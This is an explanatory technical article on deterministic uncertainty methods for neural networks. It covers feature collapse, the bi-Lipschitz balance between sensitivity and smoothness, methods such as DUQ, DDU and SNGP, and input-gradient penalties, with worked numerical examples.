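# Deterministic uncertainty methods and the balance between sensitivity and smoothness in neural network representations

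## What is a deterministic uncertainty method?

A deterministic uncertainty method (DUM) estimates the uncertainty of a neural network's prediction from one run of the input through the network (a forward pass), with fixed weights. On the way to its prediction, the network computes a vector of numbers called the hidden representation, and most DUMs measure how far this vector lies from those of the training data. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) coined the name for a scattered group of methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. The main alternatives compare the predictions of several networks, or of one network under random changes, so they require several times as much computation.

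Classifiers need such a score because they return an answer for any input. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) describes a network trained on pictures of cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The picture itself is fine, but the network has outputs only for cats and dogs, so it divides its probability between the two, and the split may well be 99 to 1. The bird is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. OOD detection means flagging such inputs, which is the best one can do with the bird because neither label is correct. OOD generalisation is a separate goal, which is to predict correctly on shifted inputs, such as pictures of dogs in snow when the network was trained only on pictures of dogs indoors.

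### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, which collecting more of the same kind cannot remove. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, give the typical aleatoric case as sensor noise, which persists however many readings an engineer collects. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, give the example of a handwritten 3 that resembles an 8. The bird is an epistemic case because training on a few hundred labelled birds, with a third output added, would resolve the uncertainty.

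In principle, adding an input to the training set and retraining can distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. According to Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, epistemic uncertainty at that input should then fall, while aleatoric uncertainty should not. They trained networks on growing shares of Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits to which they had added ambiguous ones. They measured epistemic uncertainty by the density of training representations around an input, and aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities. With more data, density rose, indicating lower epistemic uncertainty, while entropy stayed roughly the same.

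Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends partly on the modeller's choices. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the features. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, contains some cats and dogs that nobody can tell apart at 32 by 32 pixels. This ambiguity is aleatoric because more photographs of that size wouldn't reduce it, but photographs with a higher resolution would remove it.

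How much the distinction matters in practice depends on the data. In active learning, an uncertainty score is used to pick which examples to label next, and labelling hopelessly ambiguous examples wastes money. Mukhoti and colleagues built a deliberately extreme pool, with 60 ambiguous digits for every clean one. Selecting examples by their epistemic score gave 70% accuracy with 240 labelled examples, while selecting by the entropy of an ordinary classifier never gave more than about 50%. But when Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran active learning on two tabular data sets and CIFAR-10 in *probly*, a software library with a benchmark, scores of total uncertainty did at least as well as purely epistemic ones.

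### Why softmax confidence need not fall far from the data

A classifier usually ends in a softmax layer. It takes one score per class, z_1 to z_C, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

Two common uncertainty scores are one minus the largest probability, and the entropy −Σ p_c log p_c, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes and a linear last layer, the probability of one class, say "dog", is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), where h is the representation and w·h + b is proportional to the signed distance of h from the decision boundary. On the boundary, p is 0.5. When w·h + b is 5, p is 0.993, and when it is 10, p is 0.99995. This calculation doesn't use the position of the training data, so a representation far from the boundary on the dog side gets a confident "dog" prediction even if no training dog was near it.

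Mukhoti and colleagues show that the main problem with softmax confidence on unfamiliar inputs is that it is inconsistent, not that it is always high. They trained five softmax networks on the same one-dimensional data, which had a gap in the middle. All five had high entropy where the classes overlapped, but in the gap some had high entropy and others had low entropy. A single network's entropy is therefore a fairly good guide to whether an input is ambiguous, but a poor guide to whether it is unfamiliar.

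This is easy to see with two moons, a toy data set of two interleaved crescents of points in the plane, one per class. Because the inputs have only two dimensions, researchers can colour every point of the plane by a model's certainty there. Van Amersfoort and colleagues generated the data with the scikit-learn library, and *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) repeats the experiment with the generator's noise set to 0.1. Both studies compare a deep ensemble, which averages several networks trained from different random starting weights, with deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the DUM that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed.

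In the 2020 experiment, the ensemble was uncertain only along the decision boundary and certain everywhere else, even where there was no data. Its members had all learned nearly the same diagonal boundary, so they agreed with each other even far from the data. DUQ was certain on the crescents and uncertain away from them, including in the space between the two. One shouldn't read too much into this result. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that a Gaussian process, a classical statistical model, gets the same result as DUQ, and they suspect that ensemble members differ more on harder image data. On their CIFAR-10 test, an ensemble of five networks did slightly better than DUQ.

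### From input to score

A DUM has two parts. The feature extractor maps the input x to its representation f(x), and the uncertainty head turns f(x) into an uncertainty score and often a prediction.

In DUQ, the extractor is a convolutional network without its softmax layer, which turns the bird image into a vector. The head stores one centroid for cats and one for dogs, each a running average of that class's training representations. For each class, it computes a kernel value that is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) describes the predicted class as the one with the largest kernel value, and the uncertainty as one minus that value. If the bird gets 0.08 for "cat" and 0.11 for "dog", the output is "dog" with an uncertainty of 0.89. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, but kernel values need not, so the head can return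 low values for every class.

Other heads use the same kind of vector differently. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the softmax but first checks the density of training representations at f(x). If the density is low, as one hopes it is for the bird, epistemic uncertainty is high and the softmax output should not be trusted. If it is high, the softmax entropy separates a clear dog from an ambiguous one. The same split between extractor and head also works for regression, where the network predicts a quantity. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) combines a distance-preserving extractor with interchangeable output heads.

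The head receives only f(x), so if the extractor maps the bird to the same place as the dogs, no head can distinguish them. This failure is called feature collapse.

### What the alternatives cost

DUMs are appealing largely because they save computation and memory. A deep ensemble of five members, the common size according to Gillis and Trappenberg, requires training and storing five networks and running all five on every input. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train because it uses only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and the Monte Carlo version also does this at prediction time, running each input through the network many times.

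Both estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between predictions. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus a term for disagreement, called mutual information. Mukhoti and colleagues use this identity to show that if two inputs have averaged predictions with the same entropy, but the ensemble members disagree more about the first, then the members' average entropy must be lower on the first. At least one member is therefore more confident on the first input, even though the greater disagreement suggests that input is less familiar. A softmax network trained on its own may behave like that member.

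Estimating uncertainty from disagreement between networks also has weaknesses. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the networks sampled by dropout stay close to one solution and tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) says that neither ensembles nor dropout are reliably distance-aware there, meaning that their uncertainty may not rise with distance from the data. Still, the members of an ensemble can arrive at quite different explanations of the same data, while a DUM, as a single network with fixed weights, represents only one.

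Van Amersfoort and colleagues timed one epoch, a full pass over the training data, on a single graphics card. An ordinary softmax network took 21 seconds and a five-member ensemble took 105. DUQ took 27 seconds without the gradient penalty that its uncertainty estimates rely on and 103 with it, so it saved almost no training time compared with the ensemble. At test time, when real-time systems need speed, DUQ was 25% slower than one softmax network but about four times faster than the ensemble.

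### Measuring the quality of an uncertainty score

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions on ordinary test data, is the first thing to check, because a method that improves uncertainty estimates can also make predictions worse.

Researchers usually measure OOD detection by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. van Amersfoort and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and used the handwritten digits of MNIST as the unfamiliar set. DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.861 for a five-member ensemble and 0.843 for a single softmax network. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a score can have an excellent AUROC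 without being interpretable as a probability.

The AUROC can also be calculated for correct and incorrect predictions on familiar data, where it measures how well uncertainty distinguishes errors from correct predictions. Selective prediction is a related test in which the model abstains on its most uncertain inputs. Evaluators then plot accuracy on the remaining inputs against the share rejected.

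Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Of all predictions made with 90% confidence, about 90% should be right; if only 80% are, the gap is 0.10. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Its value depends on the choice of bins. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts how a model behaves under shift. Postels and colleagues use "calibration" more loosely, for how well uncertainty tracks a model's errors as the data shift.

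Two methods can match on accuracy and calibration but differ in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues, a plain softmax network and DDU both had about 96.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.85%. With street-view house numbers (the SVHN data set) as the unfamiliar inputs, DDU's density had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for the softmax entropy.

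Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors are different tasks, and this is the distinction people most often miss. The 3 that looks like an 8 belongs to the training distribution, so an OOD detector should let it pass, but the prediction is quite likely wrong, so an error predictor should flag it. A dog in light fog may be unfamiliar and still get the right label. Postels and colleagues add that a method can do well at OOD detection without considering the predictive model at all, but it has to consider the model to predict that model's mistakes. They found that DUMs did well at OOD detection but tracked errors poorly under distribution shift.

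Hofman and colleagues provide the most recent evidence for treating the tasks separately. With a standard ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a plain single model was highly competitive at selective prediction. Several methods, including the deep ensemble, clearly beat it at far-OOD detection, where the unfamiliar inputs were textures and photographs of plants and animals. Ordinary softmax confidence is hard to improve on if the only goal is to catch likely mistakes on familiar data.

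Detecting wrong predictions and detecting OOD inputs are still related tasks. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tuned DUQ on CIFAR-10 by its AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions, without any OOD data, and the settings they found also gave strong OOD detection. This is useful because nobody has a sample of the unexpected inputs a model will meet in deployment. However, it is only one result on one pair of data sets.

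### The families of methods

Postels and colleagues sort DUMs by two choices: how a method shapes the representation, and how it reads uncertainty from it.

| | Distance to class centroids | Gaussian process | Density of representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preserve distances** | DUQ | SNGP, DUE | DDU |
| **Preserve information** | – | – | MIR, PostNet, invertible networks |

Methods in the upper row use the bi-Lipschitz condition, which bounds the distance between two representations from below and above by multiples of the distance between their inputs. DUQ does this by penalising gradients during training, while SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) and DDU rescale the network's weights. Methods in the lower row make the network retain more about the input than its task requires. MIR, for instance, adds a branch that must reconstruct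 the input from the representation. Invertible networks consist of layers that can be run backwards, so they cannot discard any information about the input before the final classification step.

Preserving distances requires a sensible distance between inputs, which is hard to choose for images. The weight rescaling in SNGP, DUE and DDU corresponds to ordinary Euclidean distance, under which an image of a dog moved a few pixels to the left may lie further from the original than an image of a different animal in the same pose. Preserving information doesn't require choosing a distance, but a representation can contain all the information about a bird and still place it among the dogs.

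## Why should hidden representations be both sensitive and smooth?

Hidden representations should be sensitive to prevent feature collapse, which makes a DUM miss unfamiliar inputs. They should also be smooth so that the feature extractor doesn't map ordinary inputs far from the training data, because that would cause false alarms.

### Why classifiers discard information

Researchers usually train classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss depends only on this probability, so if ear shape is enough to separate the training cats from the training dogs, a network that represents only ear shape can do as well as one that also represents beaks and feathers. The network that represents only ear shape may then give an owl with pointed ear tufts a representation similar to those of cats.

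Discarding information can help a classifier. Lighting and background vary a lot between photographs without changing the label, so a network that discards them has less irrelevant detail to overfit. Van Amersfoort and colleagues, who coined the term feature collapse in their 2020 paper, note that it can improve accuracy but hurts out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) gives the same argument in information-theoretic terms. Training with cross-entropy maximises a bound on the mutual information between the representation and the label, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Once one feature determines the label, the mutual information is at its maximum, so the training objective does not encourage the network to learn a second feature that also determines the label.

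To test this, the researchers added an extra clue to handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel revealed the class. A standard residual network made no errors on the training data, but when they removed the pixel at test time, it got 74% of the digits wrong, although the digits were as legible as before. In another version, each class had its own background texture, and shuffling the textures at test time raised the error to 88%. Changing the loss helped somewhat. For an invertible network, adding terms that discouraged label information outside the class scores cut the error on the pixel version from 57% to 35%.

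Cross-entropy isn't the only culprit. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied deep kernel learning, which trains a neural network together with a Gaussian process on top of its features. The training objective includes a penalty

log |K + σ²I|

where K contains the similarity of every pair of training points in feature space, and σ² is the noise variance. For two points with similarity k, the determinant is (1 + σ²)² − k². With σ² = 0.1, it is 1.21 when the features are far apart (k = 0) and 0.21 when they coincide (k = 1). Minimising the penalty therefore rewards moving features together, and the 2021 paper includes a proof of a general version of this.

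The penalty only involves training points, so it doesn't determine where unfamiliar inputs land. The paper illustrates where they can land with a toy experiment, which uses two clusters of class data in the plane and a grid of unrelated points around them. An unconstrained network squashed the plane into a single line, and a marked point that had been far from both classes landed on top of the class data. A network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, which caps how far each layer's weights can stretch its input, kept the relative distances between the points.

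High accuracy doesn't rule out feature collapse. In the same paper, a deep kernel method called SV-DKL reached 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an unconstrained extractor, but its AUROC against SVHN was 0.498, which is about chance. With a constrained extractor, the AUROC was 0.959. For a second method, GPDNN, the AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.958. However, the constrained extractor was a Wide ResNet and the unconstrained one was an older VGG-19 network, so the improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone. A comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues also varied both the architecture and the constraint. They trained networks on Dirty-MNIST and found that two older architectures, VGG-16 and LeNet, gave pictures of clothing similar feature densities to the digits, while a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation separated them better.

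Narrow training data may worsen the loss of information. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a particularly severe drop in effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which representations vary, when supervised training uses data from a single domain. This drop is related to but distinct from neural collapse, in which each class's training representations converge on a single point.

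### The two bounds

The bi-Lipschitz condition puts sensitivity and smoothness into one formula. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two inputs and ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ the distance between their representations. For every pair of inputs, the condition requires

L1 · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L2 · d(x, x′)

where L1 and L2 are positive constants. If L1 is 0.5 and L2 is 2, for example, two inputs that are 3 apart must have representations between 1.5 and 6 apart. The lower bound expresses sensitivity and prevents distinct inputs from landing on the same spot. The upper bound expresses smoothness and prevents a tiny change to an input, such as a little camera noise, from throwing its representation far away.

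An extractor can easily have one property without the other. As van Amersfoort and colleagues point out, a constant function satisfies the upper bound for any L2. It is perfectly smooth but useless for detection, because every cat, dog and bird gets the same representation. An extractor that sent every distinct image to its own random place, far from all the others, would be sensitive but not smooth. A slightly brighter copy of a training image of a dog would land as far from the training dogs as a bird does, so the head could recognise only exact copies of training images as familiar.

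Some evidence from trained networks suggests that making a network smoother doesn't by itself improve OOD detection. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) compares four networks with the same architecture, all trained on CIFAR-10. Three were trained adversarially, on inputs with small perturbations chosen to cause errors, which tends to make a network smoother. With few exceptions, these three were worse at detecting OOD inputs than the fourth, and the loss in detection followed the loss in ordinary accuracy. This isn't a clean test of smoothness, because adversarial training also changes which features a network learns, and the paper attributes the decline to feature quality.

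The lower bound can't hold for every possible image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), while the Wide ResNet in the 2021 experiments represents it with 640. A continuous map from the larger space to the smaller one must give some distinct inputs the same representation. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the journal paper on SNGP, therefore call strict distance preservation impossible and likely undesirable, and aim for an approximate version. Most arrays of 3,072 numbers look like static, though, and the lower bound only needs to hold for inputs that a model might actually meet.

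### A worked example

Suppose that the inputs are points (x1, x2) in the plane, the training data lie near the origin, and the head computes a familiarity score

exp(−d²/2)

where d is now the distance of the representation from the origin. A score of 1 means familiar and a score of 0 means unfamiliar. The point (0, 0.1) is ordinary and the point (0, 10) is not. Three possible feature extractors give these scores:

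| Extractor | L1 | L2 | Score of ordinary (0, 0.1) | Score of unfamiliar (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1, 0.01·x2) | 0.01 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| (x1, x2) | 1 | 1 | 0.995 | nearly 0 |
| (x1, 100·x2) | 1 | 100 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

The extractor that shrinks x2 moves the unfamiliar point to (0, 0.1), next to the training data, so its score is exp(−0.005) = 0.995 and the model fails to flag it. The extractor that stretches x2 moves the ordinary point to (0, 10), so its score is exp(−50) and the model wrongly flags it. Only the identity map, which leaves points where they are, handles both points correctly.

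Stretching everything equally would do no harm, because the kernel has a length scale ℓ, which sets how quickly the score falls with distance:

exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

If the extractor multiplies both coordinates by 100, setting ℓ to 100 restores every score exactly. The ratio L2/L1 therefore matters much more than the individual values of L1 and L2. The ratio is 1 for the identity map and 100 for the other two extractors in the table.

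No length scale can compensate for the large ratio in this example. With the extractor (x1, 0.01·x2), setting ℓ to 0.01 lowers the score of the unfamiliar point (0, 10) to exp(−50), so it is detected, but the ordinary point (0.1, 0) then gets the same score. Multiplying this extractor's output by 100 gives (100·x1, x2), which is the overreacting extractor with the axes swapped. The same distortion can thus cause missed detections or false alarms, depending on the length scale.

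All three extractors satisfy the bi-Lipschitz condition for some constants, so we learn little from knowing only that a network is bi-Lipschitz. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states that a network with feature collapse violates the condition, which is true under the paper's strict definition of collapse, where distinct inputs get identical representations. But near-collapse is just as bad in practice and can satisfy the condition with a small L1. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, the first SNGP paper, also required L1 < 1 < L2. This excludes no additional networks, because lowering L1 or raising L2 never breaks the bi-Lipschitz inequalities.

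### Which changes should matter?

A ratio of 1, which means the extractor preserves all distances up to a common factor, is ideal only if every change to the input matters equally. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate why this might not hold with two features, x1 and x2, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x1, occasionally flipped by noise. The most accurate classifier uses only x1, so the extractor can drop x2 altogether during training.

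Suppose the model now receives the input (1, 1000), whose second feature is a thousand standard deviations from anything in the training data. Should the model flag it?

Whether a model should respond to an unusual value of x2 depends on what x2 means. If the features are medical measurements, a very abnormal value is worth a doctor's attention, even if that measurement never helped predict the label. If x2 is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the model should ignore it. The training data could be identical in the two cases, so no training method can distinguish them from the data alone.

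An extractor that keeps everything, including x2, carries variation that doesn't help with the label, which can make accurate classification harder. When modellers know that a change is irrelevant, they can build that into the network. For example, convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position in an image, which makes it easier to treat a shifted dog as the same dog. Usually, though, nobody can list all the irrelevant changes in advance.

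### Pixel distance and meaning

Photographs pose the same problem in thousands of dimensions, because the Euclidean distance between pixel values is a poor guide to meaning. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. When they instead added random noise of the same size to the original photograph, the change was imperceptible.

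With pixel distance, the bi-Lipschitz condition requires the pineapple and the noise each to move the representation by at least 19·L1 and at most 19·L2. If the ratio L2/L1 were exactly 1, both would have to move it by the same amount, so perfect distance preservation would be a defect when the input distance is poor. A larger ratio allows the pineapple to move the representation further than the noise does, but it also allows the reverse, depending on what the network learns.

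In 2020, Liu and colleagues argued more optimistically that the condition usually leads a network to preserve semantically meaningful distances rather than pixel distances. They reasoned that the upper bound limits how much the representation changes under meaningless perturbations, while the lower bound ensures that it responds to meaningful changes. But neither inequality distinguishes meaningful changes from meaningless ones. That distinction has to come from the input distance d, which both SNGP papers assume to be "suitable". For sentences, a suitable distance would measure similarity of meaning rather than the number of words to edit. The mathematical guarantee applies to whichever distance one chooses, and the claim about meaning is an interpretation.

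Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. By their definition, a distance is aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, one could classify any input from those classes by finding the nearest example. An imperfect distance can still be useful, but there is no general method for finding one.

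### Two kinds of adversarial weakness

Adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail, can exploit either too much sensitivity or too much invariance. In the familiar kind, which exploits sensitivity, a change too small for people to notice flips the prediction. Those that exploit invariance change what an image shows without changing the network's output.

Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated a classifier's invariance by constructing images that look different but have identical class scores. They trained an invertible network whose output consists of the class scores plus a long remainder that the classifier doesn't use. They combined the scores from one ImageNet picture with the remainder from another and ran the network backwards to obtain a new image. It looked like the picture that had supplied the remainder, but its scores for all 1,000 classes were exactly those of the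 other picture. Any uncertainty score computed from the class scores alone would therefore be identical for the new image and the picture that supplied its scores. They produced approximately the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152 with an optimisation procedure, so the problem isn't limited to invertible networks.

Fixing a classifier's excessive sensitivity can make its excessive invariance worse, as Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST. They examined a classifier with a mathematical certificate that, for 87% of test digits, its prediction would still match the original label after any change of at most 0.4 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The certificate did not account for changes that turn one digit into another, so one of the researchers tried to make such changes by hand to 50 digits within this limit, and the team asked people to label the results. The classifier agreed with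 the human labels on only 12% of the edited digits.

The proof behind the certificate was valid, but the changes it covered were large enough to turn one digit into another, so the guaranteed stability was a mistake. When edits at the same limit changed which digit people saw, an undefended network's label matched theirs 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five networks designed to resist small perturbations.

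The MNIST experiments concern final predictions, and two inputs can get the same prediction while having different representations, so the experiments don't show that smoothness causes feature collapse. Tramèr and colleagues cite an opposite result for representations, in which it was harder to find two inputs with different labels but nearly the same class scores when the network was robust. A network can therefore be too invariant in its decisions without losing the information a DUM needs.

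### From worst-case predictions to distance awareness

Liu and colleagues use decision theory to argue that a model should be uncertain away from its training data rather than extrapolate. They divide the possible inputs into a training domain, where the model can learn how labels depend on inputs, and everything outside it, where the relationship could be anything. They then look for the prediction that minimises the worst possible expected loss.

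The loss has to be a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true distribution. One example is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The expected calibration error is unsuitable because a model that ignores its input and always predicts the overall class frequencies would get a perfect score.

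If a cat-and-dog classifier receives an input from outside its training domain and predicts "dog" with a probability of 0.99, its Brier score is 0.0002 if the label is "dog" and 0.99² + 0.99² = 1.96 if the label is "cat". A prediction of 0.5 for each class scores 0.5 either way. When nothing is known about the label, predicting 0.5 for each class therefore gives the lowest worst-case score.

The argument works for any number of classes K. For a prediction p, the Brier score when class k is correct is

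Σ p_j² − 2·p_k + 1

The score is worst when the correct class has the smallest predicted probability, which can't be more than 1/K. The sum of the squared probabilities can't be less than 1/K, so the worst-case score is at least 1 − 1/K. Only the uniform prediction achieves this value. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for a broader family of losses that includes the logarithmic score.

When the model isn't sure whether an input belongs to the training domain, their solution mixes the two predictions:

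p(y | x) = P(inside) · p_learned(y | x) + P(outside) · 1/K

If a bird has a 10% chance of being inside the domain and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99, the mixed probability of "dog" is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.549.

This theorem assumes a very pessimistic setting, in which the labels outside the domain are the ones that hurt the model most and all mistakes are equally serious. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that real conditions are often less adversarial. For example, a pickup truck is unfamiliar to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, but "truck" is still a much better guess than "frog", and a uniform prediction loses that information by giving both labels the same probability.

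The theorem also doesn't prove that distance awareness is necessary. To use the mixture, a model has to estimate the probability that an input is inside the training domain. Liu and colleagues argue that this requires a good notion of distance from the training data, and they call distance awareness a necessary condition for high-quality uncertainty. But the theorem only requires knowing whether the input belongs to the domain, which one could in principle estimate in other ways, such as with a classifier trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Distance is a reasonable way to estimate it when no such examples are available, as is usually the case.

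Distance awareness in a neural network can be split into two requirements. The output head's uncertainty must reflect distances between representations, and the feature extractor must preserve distances between inputs. The bi-Lipschitz condition formalizes the second requirement.

Their formal definition has a problem, however. It calls a model distance-aware if its uncertainty is a monotonic function of the average distance from the input to the training data. Suppose the training data are spread evenly around a ring of radius 10. The empty centre is at distance 10 from every training point, while a point on the ring is at an average distance of 4 × 10/π, or about 12.7, from the others. If uncertainty rises with average distance, the model must be more certain at the empty centre than on the training data.

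The definition in the 2020 paper uses the average squared distance, which makes the problem worse, because this average is 100 at the centre and 200 on the ring. The average squared distance from a point to the data equals a constant plus the point's squared distance from the mean of the data, so the mean is always the point of greatest certainty, even if no data are near it. In the two-moons data, the mean lies in the gap between the crescents, where DUQ was rightly uncertain.

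Distance to the nearest training point would give the right order here, with 10 at the centre and 0 on the ring. The Gaussian process that Liu and colleagues present as a classic example of distance awareness would also give the right order. With a length scale of 1, its similarity between the centre and every training point is exp(−50), so the data have almost no effect on its prediction at the centre, and its uncertainty there is close to the maximum. On the ring, nearby training points reduce the uncertainty. The Gaussian process behaves better here because it doesn't satisfy the definition as written.

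## Can a penalty on input gradients keep both properties?

A penalty on input gradients can improve uncertainty estimates in experiments, but it guarantees neither sensitivity nor smoothness. The input gradient measures how fast a network's output changes with its input. If the gradient is zero, small changes to the input have almost no effect, and if it is very large, even tiny changes have big effects. A penalty that pushes the gradient's size towards a moderate value during training therefore looks like an easy way to get both properties. DUQ, which van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020, relies on such a penalty.

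### How DUQ scores an input

For each class c, DUQ's head has a weight matrix W_c, which projects the representation f(x) to a vector of n numbers, and a centroid e_c of the same length. The kernel value for the class is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

This is a radial basis function, so it depends only on the distance between the projection and the centroid. Dividing by n turns the squared distance into an average over the coordinates. With the length scale σ = 0.1 used in the image experiments, K_c is 0.88 when the projection differs from the centroid by 0.05 in each coordinate, 0.61 when it differs by 0.1, and 0.01 when it differs by 0.3. The model predicts the class of the nearest centroid and uses the distance to that centroid as its uncertainty.

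Each class has its own matrix so that the model can discard information for one class and keep it available for the others. The matrix for dogs can discard coat colour, for example, while f(x) still contains it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that this reduces the potential for feature collapse. Separate matrices also make the head large. In their CIFAR-10 network, f(x) and each centroid have 512 numbers, so the ten matrices contain 2.6 million weights. With 1,000 classes they would contain 262 million.

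### Training the head

Instead of the usual softmax and cross-entropy, DUQ uses a one-versus-rest loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = −Σ_c [y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c)]

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a picture of a dog gets 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", the loss is −log 0.8 − log 0.9 = 0.33.

For the correct class, −log K_c is the squared distance to the centroid divided by 2nσ². This term therefore pulls the projection towards the correct centroid, more strongly at greater distances, while the other terms push it away from the wrong centroids. Researchers used kernel distances of this kind in convolutional networks in the 1990s but soon abandoned them for softmax models, partly because the training signal faded. Van Amersfoort and colleagues credit the one-versus-rest loss with solving this.

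The older networks also had unstable centroids. DUQ updates its centroids with moving averages instead of gradient descent. For each class, it keeps a running count N_c and a running sum m_c, and updates them after every batch of training examples:

N_c ← γ · N_c + (1 − γ) · (number of class-c examples in the batch)

m_c ← γ · m_c + (1 − γ) · (sum of their projections W_c f(x))

The centroid e_c is m_c / N_c. The image experiments use γ = 0.999, so each new batch enters the averages with a weight of only 0.1% and the centroids move slowly. They would still drift further out with every batch, so the researchers also penalise large network weights.

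These changes made the old design about as accurate as a softmax network. Without a gradient penalty, DUQ reached 92.4% accuracy on FashionMNIST, the same as the softmax network, and 94.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with the softmax network's 94.1%.

However, DUQ's single score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. For a digit that is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, the loss is lowest when both kernel values are 0.5. A somewhat unfamiliar digit could also have 0.5 as its largest kernel value. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to separate the two cases.

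The loss also says where training inputs should land but not where unfamiliar ones should. The gradient penalty is supposed to fill this gap.

### One-sided and two-sided penalties

DUQ adds up the kernel values of all classes and takes the gradient of this sum with respect to the input. Write G for the length of that gradient:

G = ‖∇_x Σ_c K_c‖

The two versions of the penalty are

one-sided: λ · max(0, G² − 1)

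two-sided: λ · (G² − 1)²

where the weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the classification loss. For λ = 1, they have these values:

| Gradient length G | One-sided penalty | Two-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |

The one-sided penalty can only discourage overreaction. It permits any gradient length from 0 to 1, so a network that gives every input the same output incurs no penalty. The two-sided penalty also discourages gradients shorter than 1, which is how it is supposed to promote sensitivity. It needs the outer square to do this. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* prints DUQ's penalty without the outer square, as λ(G² − 1), which is lowest when the gradient is zero and would reward collapse.

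Penalising input gradients is a much older idea than DUQ. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trace it to Drucker and Le Cun, who in 1992 pushed gradients towards zero to improve generalisation. The two-sided form comes from a 2017 method for training generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. Researchers later concluded that the one-sided penalty was better for those networks. DUQ's requirements differ, because its penalty is supposed to raise gradients that are too small.

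### Why a gradient of 1 isn't enough

The function f(x1, x2) = x1 has gradient (1, 0) at every point. This gradient has length 1, so the two-sided penalty is zero everywhere. But the function ignores x2 and gives (0, 0) and (0, 1000) the same output. A classifier could have this form if it ignores a medical measurement that never helped predict the label, even when the measurement is abnormal.

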